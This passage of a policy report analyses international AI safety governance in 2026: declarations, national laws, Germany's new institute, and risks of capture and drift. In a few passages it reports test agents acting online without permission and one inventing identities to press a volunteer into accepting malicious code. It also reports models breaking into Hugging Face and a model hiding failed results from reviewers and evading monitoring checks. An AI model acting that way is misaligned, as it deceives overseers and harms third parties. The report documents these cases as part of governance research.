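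Small differences between the published versions also suggest a hurried text. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification, the item that matters most for a review.

### Who signed, and who stayed away

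Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list of 9 November also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, among them LawZero, which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. The declaration remains open, so more may sign.

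The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign. Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission had signed the September call but did not sign this one. A common framework for evaluation would therefore start without most of the governments that have been building one since 2024.

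Some countries have changed position between declarations. At an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on AI and Britain refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson saying the statement lacked practical clarity and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In November 2026 Britain signed and China did not, so neither country's absence is necessarily permanent. The United States stayed out both times, and reportedly disliked the Paris statement's emphasis on multilateralism and diversity.

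The Trump administration does sign joint declarations on AI when they protect American technology. In the same month as the Paris meeting, officials from the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). A government can support that aim without letting other countries examine how it supervises its own companies.

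### Britain's plan for Manchester

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that the goal was a common set of global principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need, as reported in the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He gave the outline on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails:

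- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

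The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testing body. Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Britain is seeking this agreement before it has an AI law of its own.

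The G20 solves one problem that Paris had, because the United States and China are already members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both of them. But the G20 works by consensus, so either can weaken the text, and as recently as September the members agreed to be wary of new AI regulators. Enikos describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions within the British government. If Britain falls back on a "coalition of the willing", the phrase in the Greek headline, it will probably end up with a list of countries much like the one from Paris.

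The four guardrails are also about developers. Experts would check companies, and companies would report to governments. But no one would check what governments did with this information, so a government could sign the compact and ignore every report it received.

The G20 has gone further before, in finance. In 2009, when Britain last held the presidency, G20 leaders met in London after the banking crisis and set up the Financial Stability Board. Its members agreed to peer reviews of how they supervise finance, and the board publishes the reports. It reviewed the United States in 2013 and China in 2015. Both governments accepted this after a costly crisis, and the reviews covered rules that regulators had worked on for decades. Frontier AI has not yet had such a crisis and does not yet have such rules, though the standards that the British institute is due to publish could be a first step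 towards them.

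## Are national AI safety rules becoming alike, and why?

National AI safety rules are becoming alike to some extent, which should make it easier to agree on the standards that Britain wants the G20 to adopt. Since 2023 several legislatures have passed similarly structured laws on frontier models. But these laws cover different models and set very different penalties, and Britain and the US federal government have no such law.

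### The rules in late 2026

Coverage under most of these laws depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough guide to its capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its riskiest class, and the AI Office can add models below that threshold. The threshold in the American states and South Korea is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

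In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California passed its law, S.B. 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. All three require large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies, rather than testing its models.

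President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that invites companies to share frontier models with the government before release. It creates no licence or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability that would decide which models the scheme covers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so outsiders can't check the threshold. Congress may go further. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

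Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the act sets no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and to send the results to the science ministry. The South Korean government promised to wait at least a year before fining anyone.

| | EU, including Germany | UK | US federal | California, New York, Illinois | China | Japan | South Korea |
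|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Makers of the riskiest general-purpose models | Nobody | Nobody | Large developers, by methods they choose and publish | Providers of public AI services | Nobody | Makers of the largest models |
| What triggers the duty | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | No duty | No duty; a secret benchmark for the voluntary scheme | 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, revenue above $500 million | The service could sway opinion | No duty | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria |
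| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, under the code | None | None | 15 days, or 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within hours, under general cybersecurity rules | None | A system for handling incidents, no fixed deadline |
| Independent checks | In the code, with exceptions | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yearly audit in Illinois only | Assessment and filing with the state | Voluntary | Encouraged |
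| Penalties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | Fines, suspension of the service | None | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Institute's legal powers | AI Office: documents, evaluation, restriction. German institute: none | None | None | No institute; attorneys general enforce | None; regulators hold the powers | None | None; the ministry can investigate and order changes |

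### Closer on procedure, apart on scope

In late 2023 the US federal government was arguably ahead of all others in regulating frontier models, because President Biden's order had imposed testing and reporting duties on developers. President Trump revoked them in January 2025, according to Linklaters, so US policy moved away from the EU's just as the EU's duties were about to begin.

The states moved the other way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all require companies to secure their models against theft. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American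 Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

CSIS is too generous in calling these nine measures an emerging global baseline. One is a California bill that the governor vetoed, two are bills that had not passed, and none comes from Asia or Britain. The comparison shows that American states and the EU agree on procedure, and that the large companies can accept it.

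They are much less alike in which models and harms they cover. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations triggers the full set of duties in the EU and none under the California, New York or Illinois thresholds. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On that count, the EU covered about six times as many models as the states did. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much computing they used.

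American laws also define catastrophe narrowly. The newer ones set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU's list of serious incidents includes breaches of fundamental rights, harm to the environment and serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, companies should report those cybersecurity breaches within five days. Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a company could argue that a similar breach falls outside the American definitions.

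The penalties differ even more. The EU's maximum fine for Alphabet would be thousands of times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation. The violations listed in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) are failures to publish a document, get an audit or report an incident, and don't include releasing a model after a bad test result.

Two stronger measures have lost support. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined includes that requirement. Lawmakers in California and New York added mandatory outside evaluation to their bills, then removed it. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and the EU's code requires outside evaluation unless a model resembles one already judged safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

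China is the hardest country to classify. Its government has issued voluntary frameworks that address loss of control over AI, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report. These frameworks bring its stated goals closer to those of Western governments. But its binding rules still stem from concern about public opinion, and they would not cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

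Researchers have tried to measure how alike national AI rules are, with mixed results. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI laws and enforcement in the EU, Britain, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States, and found that their approaches differ significantly. Nizza (2025) used software to compare the language of EU and American AI law and found that the two rest on incompatible legal "grammars". But two laws can require the same test in different words, so comparing their language may miss similar duties. Results also depend on which documents researchers choose. Spill describes a study that sorted national AI strategies into four types. It classed the United States as growth-oriented based on the 2025 Action Plan, but a White House text from March 2026 would have put the country in a different group.

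None of these studies tracks the same duties in many countries year by year, but the table gives a rough idea of the change. In 2023, none of the legislatures it covers had passed a law requiring developers to assess the risks of frontier models in particular. By late 2026, the EU, three American states and South Korea had passed one.

### Germany's new institute

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI safety and security institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that it would begin as a virtual body inside two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which oversees telecoms and energy networks, handles other safety questions. The government announced the launch on 31 August. The institute opened in Berlin,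 according to Invest in Berlin, but four cities were competing to be its permanent home.

The institute will assess models and advise the government without regulating anyone. Industry groups wanted this, arguing that developers cooperate more readily with a body that can't punish them. But the institute is part of the Federal Network Agency, which also coordinates German enforcement of the AI Act, according to the agency's own announcement (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). This may make it difficult to keep the institute's work separate from regulation. CFG had a similar doubt about the AI Office.

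Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, wants a law that would exempt the institute from the rule against publicly funded bodies paying staff more than the federal government does. It also wants the institute to get access to classified material eventually. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry plans a broader second phase. Some researchers want the institute to also examine privacy and the use of AI in employment and health care.

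The largest gap is in what happens after a bad result. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, asks which authority could then demand a correction, and when the institute would have to involve the EU's AI Office. Germany is better placed than Britain because the AI Office can demand corrections. But no announced procedure sets out how a finding by the German institute would lead to a decision by the AI Office.

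Germany is also a useful case for finding causes because many possible ones were present. It had promised in the 2024 Seoul statement to support AI safety institutes, and Pralle and colleagues treat its decision to set one up as carrying out that promise. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the new body was modelled on the British one, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The Bundestag lobby register's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) records that OpenAI lobbied for an institute and offered its experience from other countries.

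Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, and the British institute was the only non-American government body among them. According to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, this made the German debate more urgent. On 12 June the American government barred foreigners from using Mythos and a sister model, and Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, warned that without catching up "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (DPA's *Minister* (2026)). The ban can't have caused the decision, because the council had met four days earlier.

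The German government acted two years after the Seoul promise, which suggests that the promise alone did not prompt it. Mythos probably determined the timing, and Britain provided the example to follow. The promise may still have made an institute the obvious response, and the existing institutes gave Germany a group worth joining.

### What else could have made the rules alike?

A handful of companies train nearly all the models these laws cover, and the same companies comment on every draft. According to Brookings, California's law largely puts into law what the big developers already say they do. CSIS found that the bills closest to industry practice passed while more demanding ones failed. The companies' role explains the content of the laws well, but it doesn't explain why Illinois requires audits when the companies' own proposals did not, or why Britain, where the same companies operate,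 has no such law.

Like the companies, some researchers and civil society groups worked on AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then led a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was vice-chair of another group on the code and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after the veto. CSIS describes this process as coevolution rather than the EU exporting its rules.

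EU rules may make similar laws elsewhere easier to pass, because a company that has to satisfy Brussels may as well use the same procedures everywhere, and then has little reason to oppose those laws. This could have softened opposition in the United States, but the American states seem to have drawn on Biden's 2023 order instead. They still use its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Trump revoked the order, and South Korea's threshold is the same. Lawmakers copying the EU would more likely have chosen its threshold of 10²⁵. South Korea's law does resemble the EU's in other ways, such as its separate duties for high-impact uses of AI and its requirement that large foreign providers appoint a local representative.

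The best-known accidents came too late to have shaped most of the laws. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Wählisch recounts that in the same month, agents that the British institute was testing acted on the live internet without permission, and one invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. By then California, New York and South Korea had their laws, and Illinois legislators had passed theirs. The incidents probably help explain what came afterwards, including the Australian inquiry's proposals and the leaders' call in September.

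Mythos came earlier and had visible effects, but they differed by country, so a shock can prompt governments to act at the same time but in different ways. In Washington it led officials to consider mandatory review before release, though they settled for a voluntary scheme and a ban on foreign users. In Germany it led to an institute.

Imitation is easiest to see among the American states. Illinois modelled its law largely on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) shows that New York's governor had earlier had her state's bill amended to bring it closer to California's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. If state legislators did plan the laws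 together, that was soft coordination too, though between states and without the Network.

The remaining explanation is international soft coordination. The strongest case for its influence is the published safety framework, the central idea in all these laws. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks, more than a year before California required them. But some developers had written frameworks before Seoul, so the summit may have spread a company practice more than it created one. The case for the Network's influence on the laws is even weaker, because it has worked on testing methods and its first guidance appeared after all the laws had passed.

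The influence of the same companies and experts seems to best explain what the laws contain, and imitation explains why the American laws are so similar to one another. Much more convergence seems unlikely, because where the companies resisted, as they did over outside evaluation, the laws diverged or didn't address the issue.

### How researchers studied share-trading rules

A similar puzzle is better documented in securities regulation. Insider trading means trading shares using information that the public doesn't have. The United States prosecuted it decades before most other countries banned it. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, found that 87 of 103 countries with stock markets had a law against it by the end of the 1990s, up from 34 before 1990. Only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone, up from 9. Companies' cost of raising money through shares fell after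 a country's first prosecution but not after it passed a law, so investors evidently distinguished between enforced and unenforced laws.

In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (2010), David Bach and Abraham Newman asked whether networks of regulators had helped these rules spread. They looked at when each country adopted a law and, separately, when it first enforced one. The usual method for such data estimates how each factor changes the chance that a country that has not yet acted will do so in a given year. The factors here included regulators' links with one another and with the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as features of the country itself. Bach and Newman concluded that the networks contributed to convergence and that the SEC played a large part in it.

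This design can separate a network's influence from a general trend because some countries had the links earlier than others. It is less able to rule out that countries sought links because they already planned to act. Governments under the OMC similarly reported reforms they had long intended to make.

In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption of standards* (2011), Martino Maggetti and Fabrizio Gilardi studied the Committee of European Securities Regulators, a network that wrote standards with no legal force of their own. Every national regulator in the EU belonged, so membership couldn't explain differences in how far countries adopted the standards. Maggetti and Gilardi instead compared adoption with each regulator's position in the network. More central regulators tended to adopt more of the standards, and regulators from countries with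 large financial industries were more likely to be central.

Central members also help to write the standards, so they may be adopting what they already do. Likewise, if American and British testing matches the Network's guidance best, the reason could be that American and British officials supplied much of the text.

### What a study of the Network would need

A study like Bach and Newman's would begin by recording when each of perhaps forty countries created an institute, first tested a frontier model, required incident reports and first acted on a bad result. Researchers would have to code what each rule requires, or they would repeat the mistake that Pollitt saw in the OECD's asterisks. They would also need yearly measures of the rival causes, such as lobbying by the main developers, national companies' sales in the EU, laws recently passed in neighbouring countries, and serious incidents.

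The Network's small size makes it hard to tell whether membership affects national rules. Suppose three of the Network's ten members (30%) and four of thirty other countries (13%) require incident reports by 2028. If those seven laws were scattered among the forty countries at random, members would still have three or more of them about 23% of the time.

All ten members also joined at the same launch, so researchers cannot compare early joiners with late ones. Germany could help, because its government intends its institute to join the growing international network of such bodies. Researchers could record German testing practice now, before the institute joins, and do the same for any other country that applies.

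Researchers could learn more from differences between members, as Maggetti and Gilardi did. They would need attendance lists, the names of each document's drafters, and records of staff exchanges and of who took part in each exercise. They could then check whether the most involved institutes changed their evaluations more than the others after the July 2026 guidance. Institutes withhold some evaluations, so a few institutes would have to let researchers read the confidential ones.

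The Network's narrow agenda does not cover fines, so comparing members' fines with their testing would help show whether the Network is making their rules more alike. If testing became more alike while fines stayed as far apart as they are now, the Network would be a plausible cause. If both converged at the same pace, the cause would probably be something else, since the Network does no work on fines.

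## How are such processes captured, and how do they drift?

Research on how the Network changes its members should also examine how they change the Network. American officials have probably shaped its guidance more than the guidance has shaped American testing. Such influence is normal, but it becomes capture when a review or network comes to serve the governments it examines, its most powerful members or the industry concerned. Drift occurs when people gradually move a body away from its original purpose without openly deciding to abandon it. Both can happen while meetings and reports continue as usual.

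### How China kept its place in a World Bank ranking

Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Some governments planned reforms around it. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) announced a pause in the report and a review of late changes to the data in the last five editions. The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why staff had changed some countries' numbers. The lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 most likely to be relevant and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

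*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that from May 2017 senior Chinese officials complained to the World Bank's leaders that China's rank of 78th in the 2017 edition didn't reflect their reforms. The Bank was then asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. That October, the staff's draft of the next edition put China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries ranked close to it had improved more.

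On 16 October a manager approved the report for printing with China ranked 85th. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the staff to work out how China would rank if they included Hong Kong's data in China's. That would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons. The staff also considered using only the better of China's two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average, but this would have raised other countries too.

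In the end, a few managers looked for data points that they could reasonably question and change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They found three, including the score for a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about how to interpret the law, and changing its score would affect no other country. The changes added nearly a point to China's score, and China finished 78th, the same rank as the year before.

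The managers didn't have to invent anything, because each change was arguable by itself. The changes were improper because the managers had started from the result they needed and searched for reasons to support it. Many countries had similar scores, so a change of less than one point was worth seven places in the ranking.

The investigators concluded that Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, had pressured staff to change specific data. Djankov denied any role. Georgieva, who by then ran the IMF, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to Taiwan News. The IMF's board later said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered the changes, but thought his aides had probably done what they believed he wanted. They didn't accuse Chinese officials of anything improper,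 and noted that governments often took an interest in their rank.

In the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the ranking measured. Most of the employees the lawyers interviewed raised this conflict of interest. The Bank could earn money by advising a government and then make its advice look effective by giving that government a better mark.

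Reviewers can also mark a country down unfairly. Djankov distrusted Azerbaijan's government and, according to the investigators, told staff to leave out three Azerbaijani reforms they had verified. He also introduced a new scoring method weeks before publication, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said this broke the Bank's policy against announcing and applying a new method in the same cycle, but none could produce a written rule.

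The World Bank (2021) ended the report that September. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, gives no single overall ranking.

Advice could create the same conflict in an AI review. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. If its staff helped a government design a testing body and then joined the team reviewing it, a bad mark would reflect on their own work.

### Friends and rivals at the Human Rights Council

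In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question one another directly about human rights and make recommendations, and the government under review says which ones it accepts. The UN created the process in 2006 after complaints that politics had distorted the work of an earlier human rights commission. Every member state is now reviewed in turn, so a country with powerful allies can't escape review just because nobody proposes it.

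The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun found that governments tend to press rivals on subjects that threaten a regime's hold on power, and to raise safer subjects with friends. A count of recommendations wouldn't reveal this bias, because a friend can make many recommendations without raising the worst problem. In a review of AI regimes, an ally of the United States might ask about its technical standards but not about whether the White House should decide which foreign testers can see a model, while a rival might ask only about the White House's role.

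But a political review can still have some effect. Terman's earlier work with Erik Voeten found that criticism from a partner carries more weight. The Human Rights Council also drew lots to set the order in which it reviewed countries, which lets researchers compare countries almost as they would in an experiment. Research using this lottery finds that the reviews led governments to grant more amnesties to political opponents.

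Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, distinguishes several goals a review may achieve, including pressure, learning, practical advice and an accurate overview of how states are doing. Politics probably harms accuracy more than it harms the other goals. A government may learn something useful from an ally's mild questions, but differences between two countries' reports will partly reflect their alliances.

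Powerful states can also stay away. Lane (2026) argues that non-cooperation and withdrawal have undermined the claim that the review covers every state. Israel missed its session in January 2013, though it took part later that year, and the United States missed its session in November 2025. If the United States stayed away from a review of AI regimes, the review would still cover many countries but few frontier developers.

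### Who lets the British institute see a model?

The AI companies helped inspire the institute that now tests them. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He recalled them saying that the pace of progress surprised even them. The institute has since relied on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it, because it has no legal power to make them share a model.

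A company can influence testing without asking for a favourable report, because it decides which model to share, how long before release, and whether to include a version without safeguards, which testers need to see everything the model can do. Testers who have annoyed a company might get its next model only days before release, and would then see less of what it can do, even if they reported honestly on what they saw.

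The British government also wants these companies as investors and suppliers. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and it signed a partnership with OpenAI that July. People can also move between government and the companies. In a 2026 letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA is not the body that tests models, so the case doesn't show that anyone has influenced a test.

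Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British companies that sell AI testing, though they admit that ministers would first have to widen its mandate. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. But an institute with a stake in the industry's growth might hesitate to say that commercial tests were poor. Japan had a similar problem before the Fukushima accident, when its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

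The institute's access also depends on Washington. The September request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior official's justification: "because they're American companies". Before the request became public, Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute and limited it to a set of American organisations, while saying it was working with the US government to widen access.

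In June the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI policy. The following month, CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to the story, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may treat a request as an order.

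The US administration's reversal in October gave American developers more freedom to work with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Most of the Network is in Britain's position, because one member can influence whether the others get to test the most important models before release.

No public evidence shows that an institute has softened a finding to please a company or Washington, but such softening would be hard to detect. At the World Bank, investigators thought that aides had guessed what the bank's president wanted and acted on it, and officials who act on a guess leave no order to find.

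### From safety to measurement

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government said the new focus reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and its AI minister spoke mainly about trust as the foundation of progress. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move from institutional safety frameworks towards rigorous, comparable methods.

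This fits the definition of drift fairly well. In 2024 the members said they wanted to minimise harm. Nobody announced in San Diego that they had given up on this goal, but it no longer appeared in the group's name or main task. The American institute, which hosted the meeting, had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier. The others may have changed the group's name to keep the United States comfortable, though no member has said so publicly.

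The British institute's change of name in February 2025 was a more open decision. Ministers said that it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so people who cared about bias knew at the time that they had lost something. But the institute was still researching the risk that people might lose control of AI, as Narayan (2026) confirmed in March in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. The House of Lords Library notes that both the current and previous governments had acknowledged this risk and supported work to reduce it. On its website, the AI Security Institute still describes its staff as the largest government team working on AI "safety and security research".

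The international AI summits changed their emphasis more than either body.

| Summit | Official name | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Dangers of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development, access and practical benefits |

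A summit with a new host and theme each time is badly suited to follow-up. In Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. The Paris hosts had adopted a much broader agenda, which made it easier for a company to miss the deadline without much embarrassment. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the audience there, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

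Some safety work survived these changes. The panel led by Bengio published its first full report just before the Paris summit and its second just before the one in New Delhi. It had its own mandate, staff and timetable, so it didn't depend on each host's enthusiasm. Drift can also reverse. Safety returned as the main theme when governments met at the Élysée Palace in November 2026, but only after a summer of incidents with AI agents.

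Testing practice can also fall behind without anyone changing a body's goals. The Network's July 2026 guidance leaves out agents, and that same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The members had run a joint exercise on agents a year earlier but had not yet turned what they learned into agreed guidance. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The Star that she lay awake worrying about "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments' ability to respond.

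The British institute's own precautions fell out of date. It had given agents internet access during a hacking test, to imitate the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, but for several weeks its outdated precautions had kept it from running tests it considered important.

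### The case for a narrower mandate

Some people who want more safety work would still defend the Network's change of focus. Countries that reject the word "safety" may agree to meet about measurement, and their work there could be useful to everyone.

US behaviour supports this argument. Since the start of 2025 the United States has announced that it is leaving UNESCO, skipped its own human rights review and declined to sign the Paris Declaration. But it stayed in the Network, hosted a meeting and supplied much of the material for the guidance. A body that asked its members to explain their policies would probably have lost the country with the most frontier developers.

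Technical work may also outlast the governments that commission it. A new minister can quickly drop a declaration, but an institute has little reason to abandon a sound way of checking an automated judge. Once several institutes use the same method, each would lose something by abandoning it, as in the matching game.

A narrow agenda can also let the most reluctant member decide what everyone discusses. The Network has left aside how to interpret results and what should happen after a bad one. That would be sensible if another body handled those subjects, but none does yet. Governments can cite their membership as proof that they are cooperating on AI safety, which makes the gap harder to see.

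The defence is convincing for the change of name, since an institute can test a dangerous ability whatever it calls itself. It is less convincing for the slow progress on agents, because testing agents is measurement by any definition and a measurement network has no reason to postpone it.

### What the British directors wrote in November

On 29 November 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter about the control of AI. Burnham's office published it the next day, and so did the institute, under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026).

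In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) reports that the directors wrote that nobody yet has a way to make sure a model always does what its developers want, and that no reliable evidence shows current techniques can make more capable systems safe. Companies are handing more of their research to AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The directors feared that AI development could speed up while people became less able to monitor it. They believed that AI's abilities could outrun human control on the present course, but called themselves "highly uncertain".

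The institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. When the model checked transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested.

The letter is good evidence that the institute's change of name in 2025 did not end its interest in loss of control, because an institute that had dropped safety from its work would be unlikely to write it. The test results are also evidence against capture by industry, because they were unflattering to a current product from a company whose goodwill the institute needs.

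The letter is weaker evidence of political independence. Burnham's office published it on the day he announced the policy it supported. That day he also told a parliamentary committee that AI had apparently helped attackers get into the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Ministers were therefore already receptive. The same letter would have been a stronger sign of independence months earlier, shortly before Burnham took office, when Manthorpe reported that AI was not a priority for his team. The letter also came from only one member of the Network, and the Network's joint publications have kept to methods.

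### Signs that something has gone wrong

The World Bank case is a reason to look at changes that reviewers make late in the process. Suppose staff revised 12 marks for influential countries after the main checks, and 11 of them went up. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 of the 12 would go up only about 0.3% of the time. This wouldn't prove capture, because governments complain only about marks that seem too low, and some complaints are justified. A fairer test would compare influential countries with others. If both complain at similar rates and one group wins far more often, the reviewers should have to explain why.

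Observers could compare the questions that a country's allies and rivals ask it. If allies never mention the subject that domestic critics raise most often, politics is probably influencing the review. Reviewers might also start accepting invitations only from countries that expect to do well.

For institutes that test models, the most useful figures would be the share of major models they see before release and how many days they get with each. A fall in either after a critical report would be a warning. So would a long run of public reports with no bad results, if independent researchers were finding serious faults in the same models. Staff leaving for AI companies would be weaker evidence, because few people know how to test frontier models and the companies pay better.

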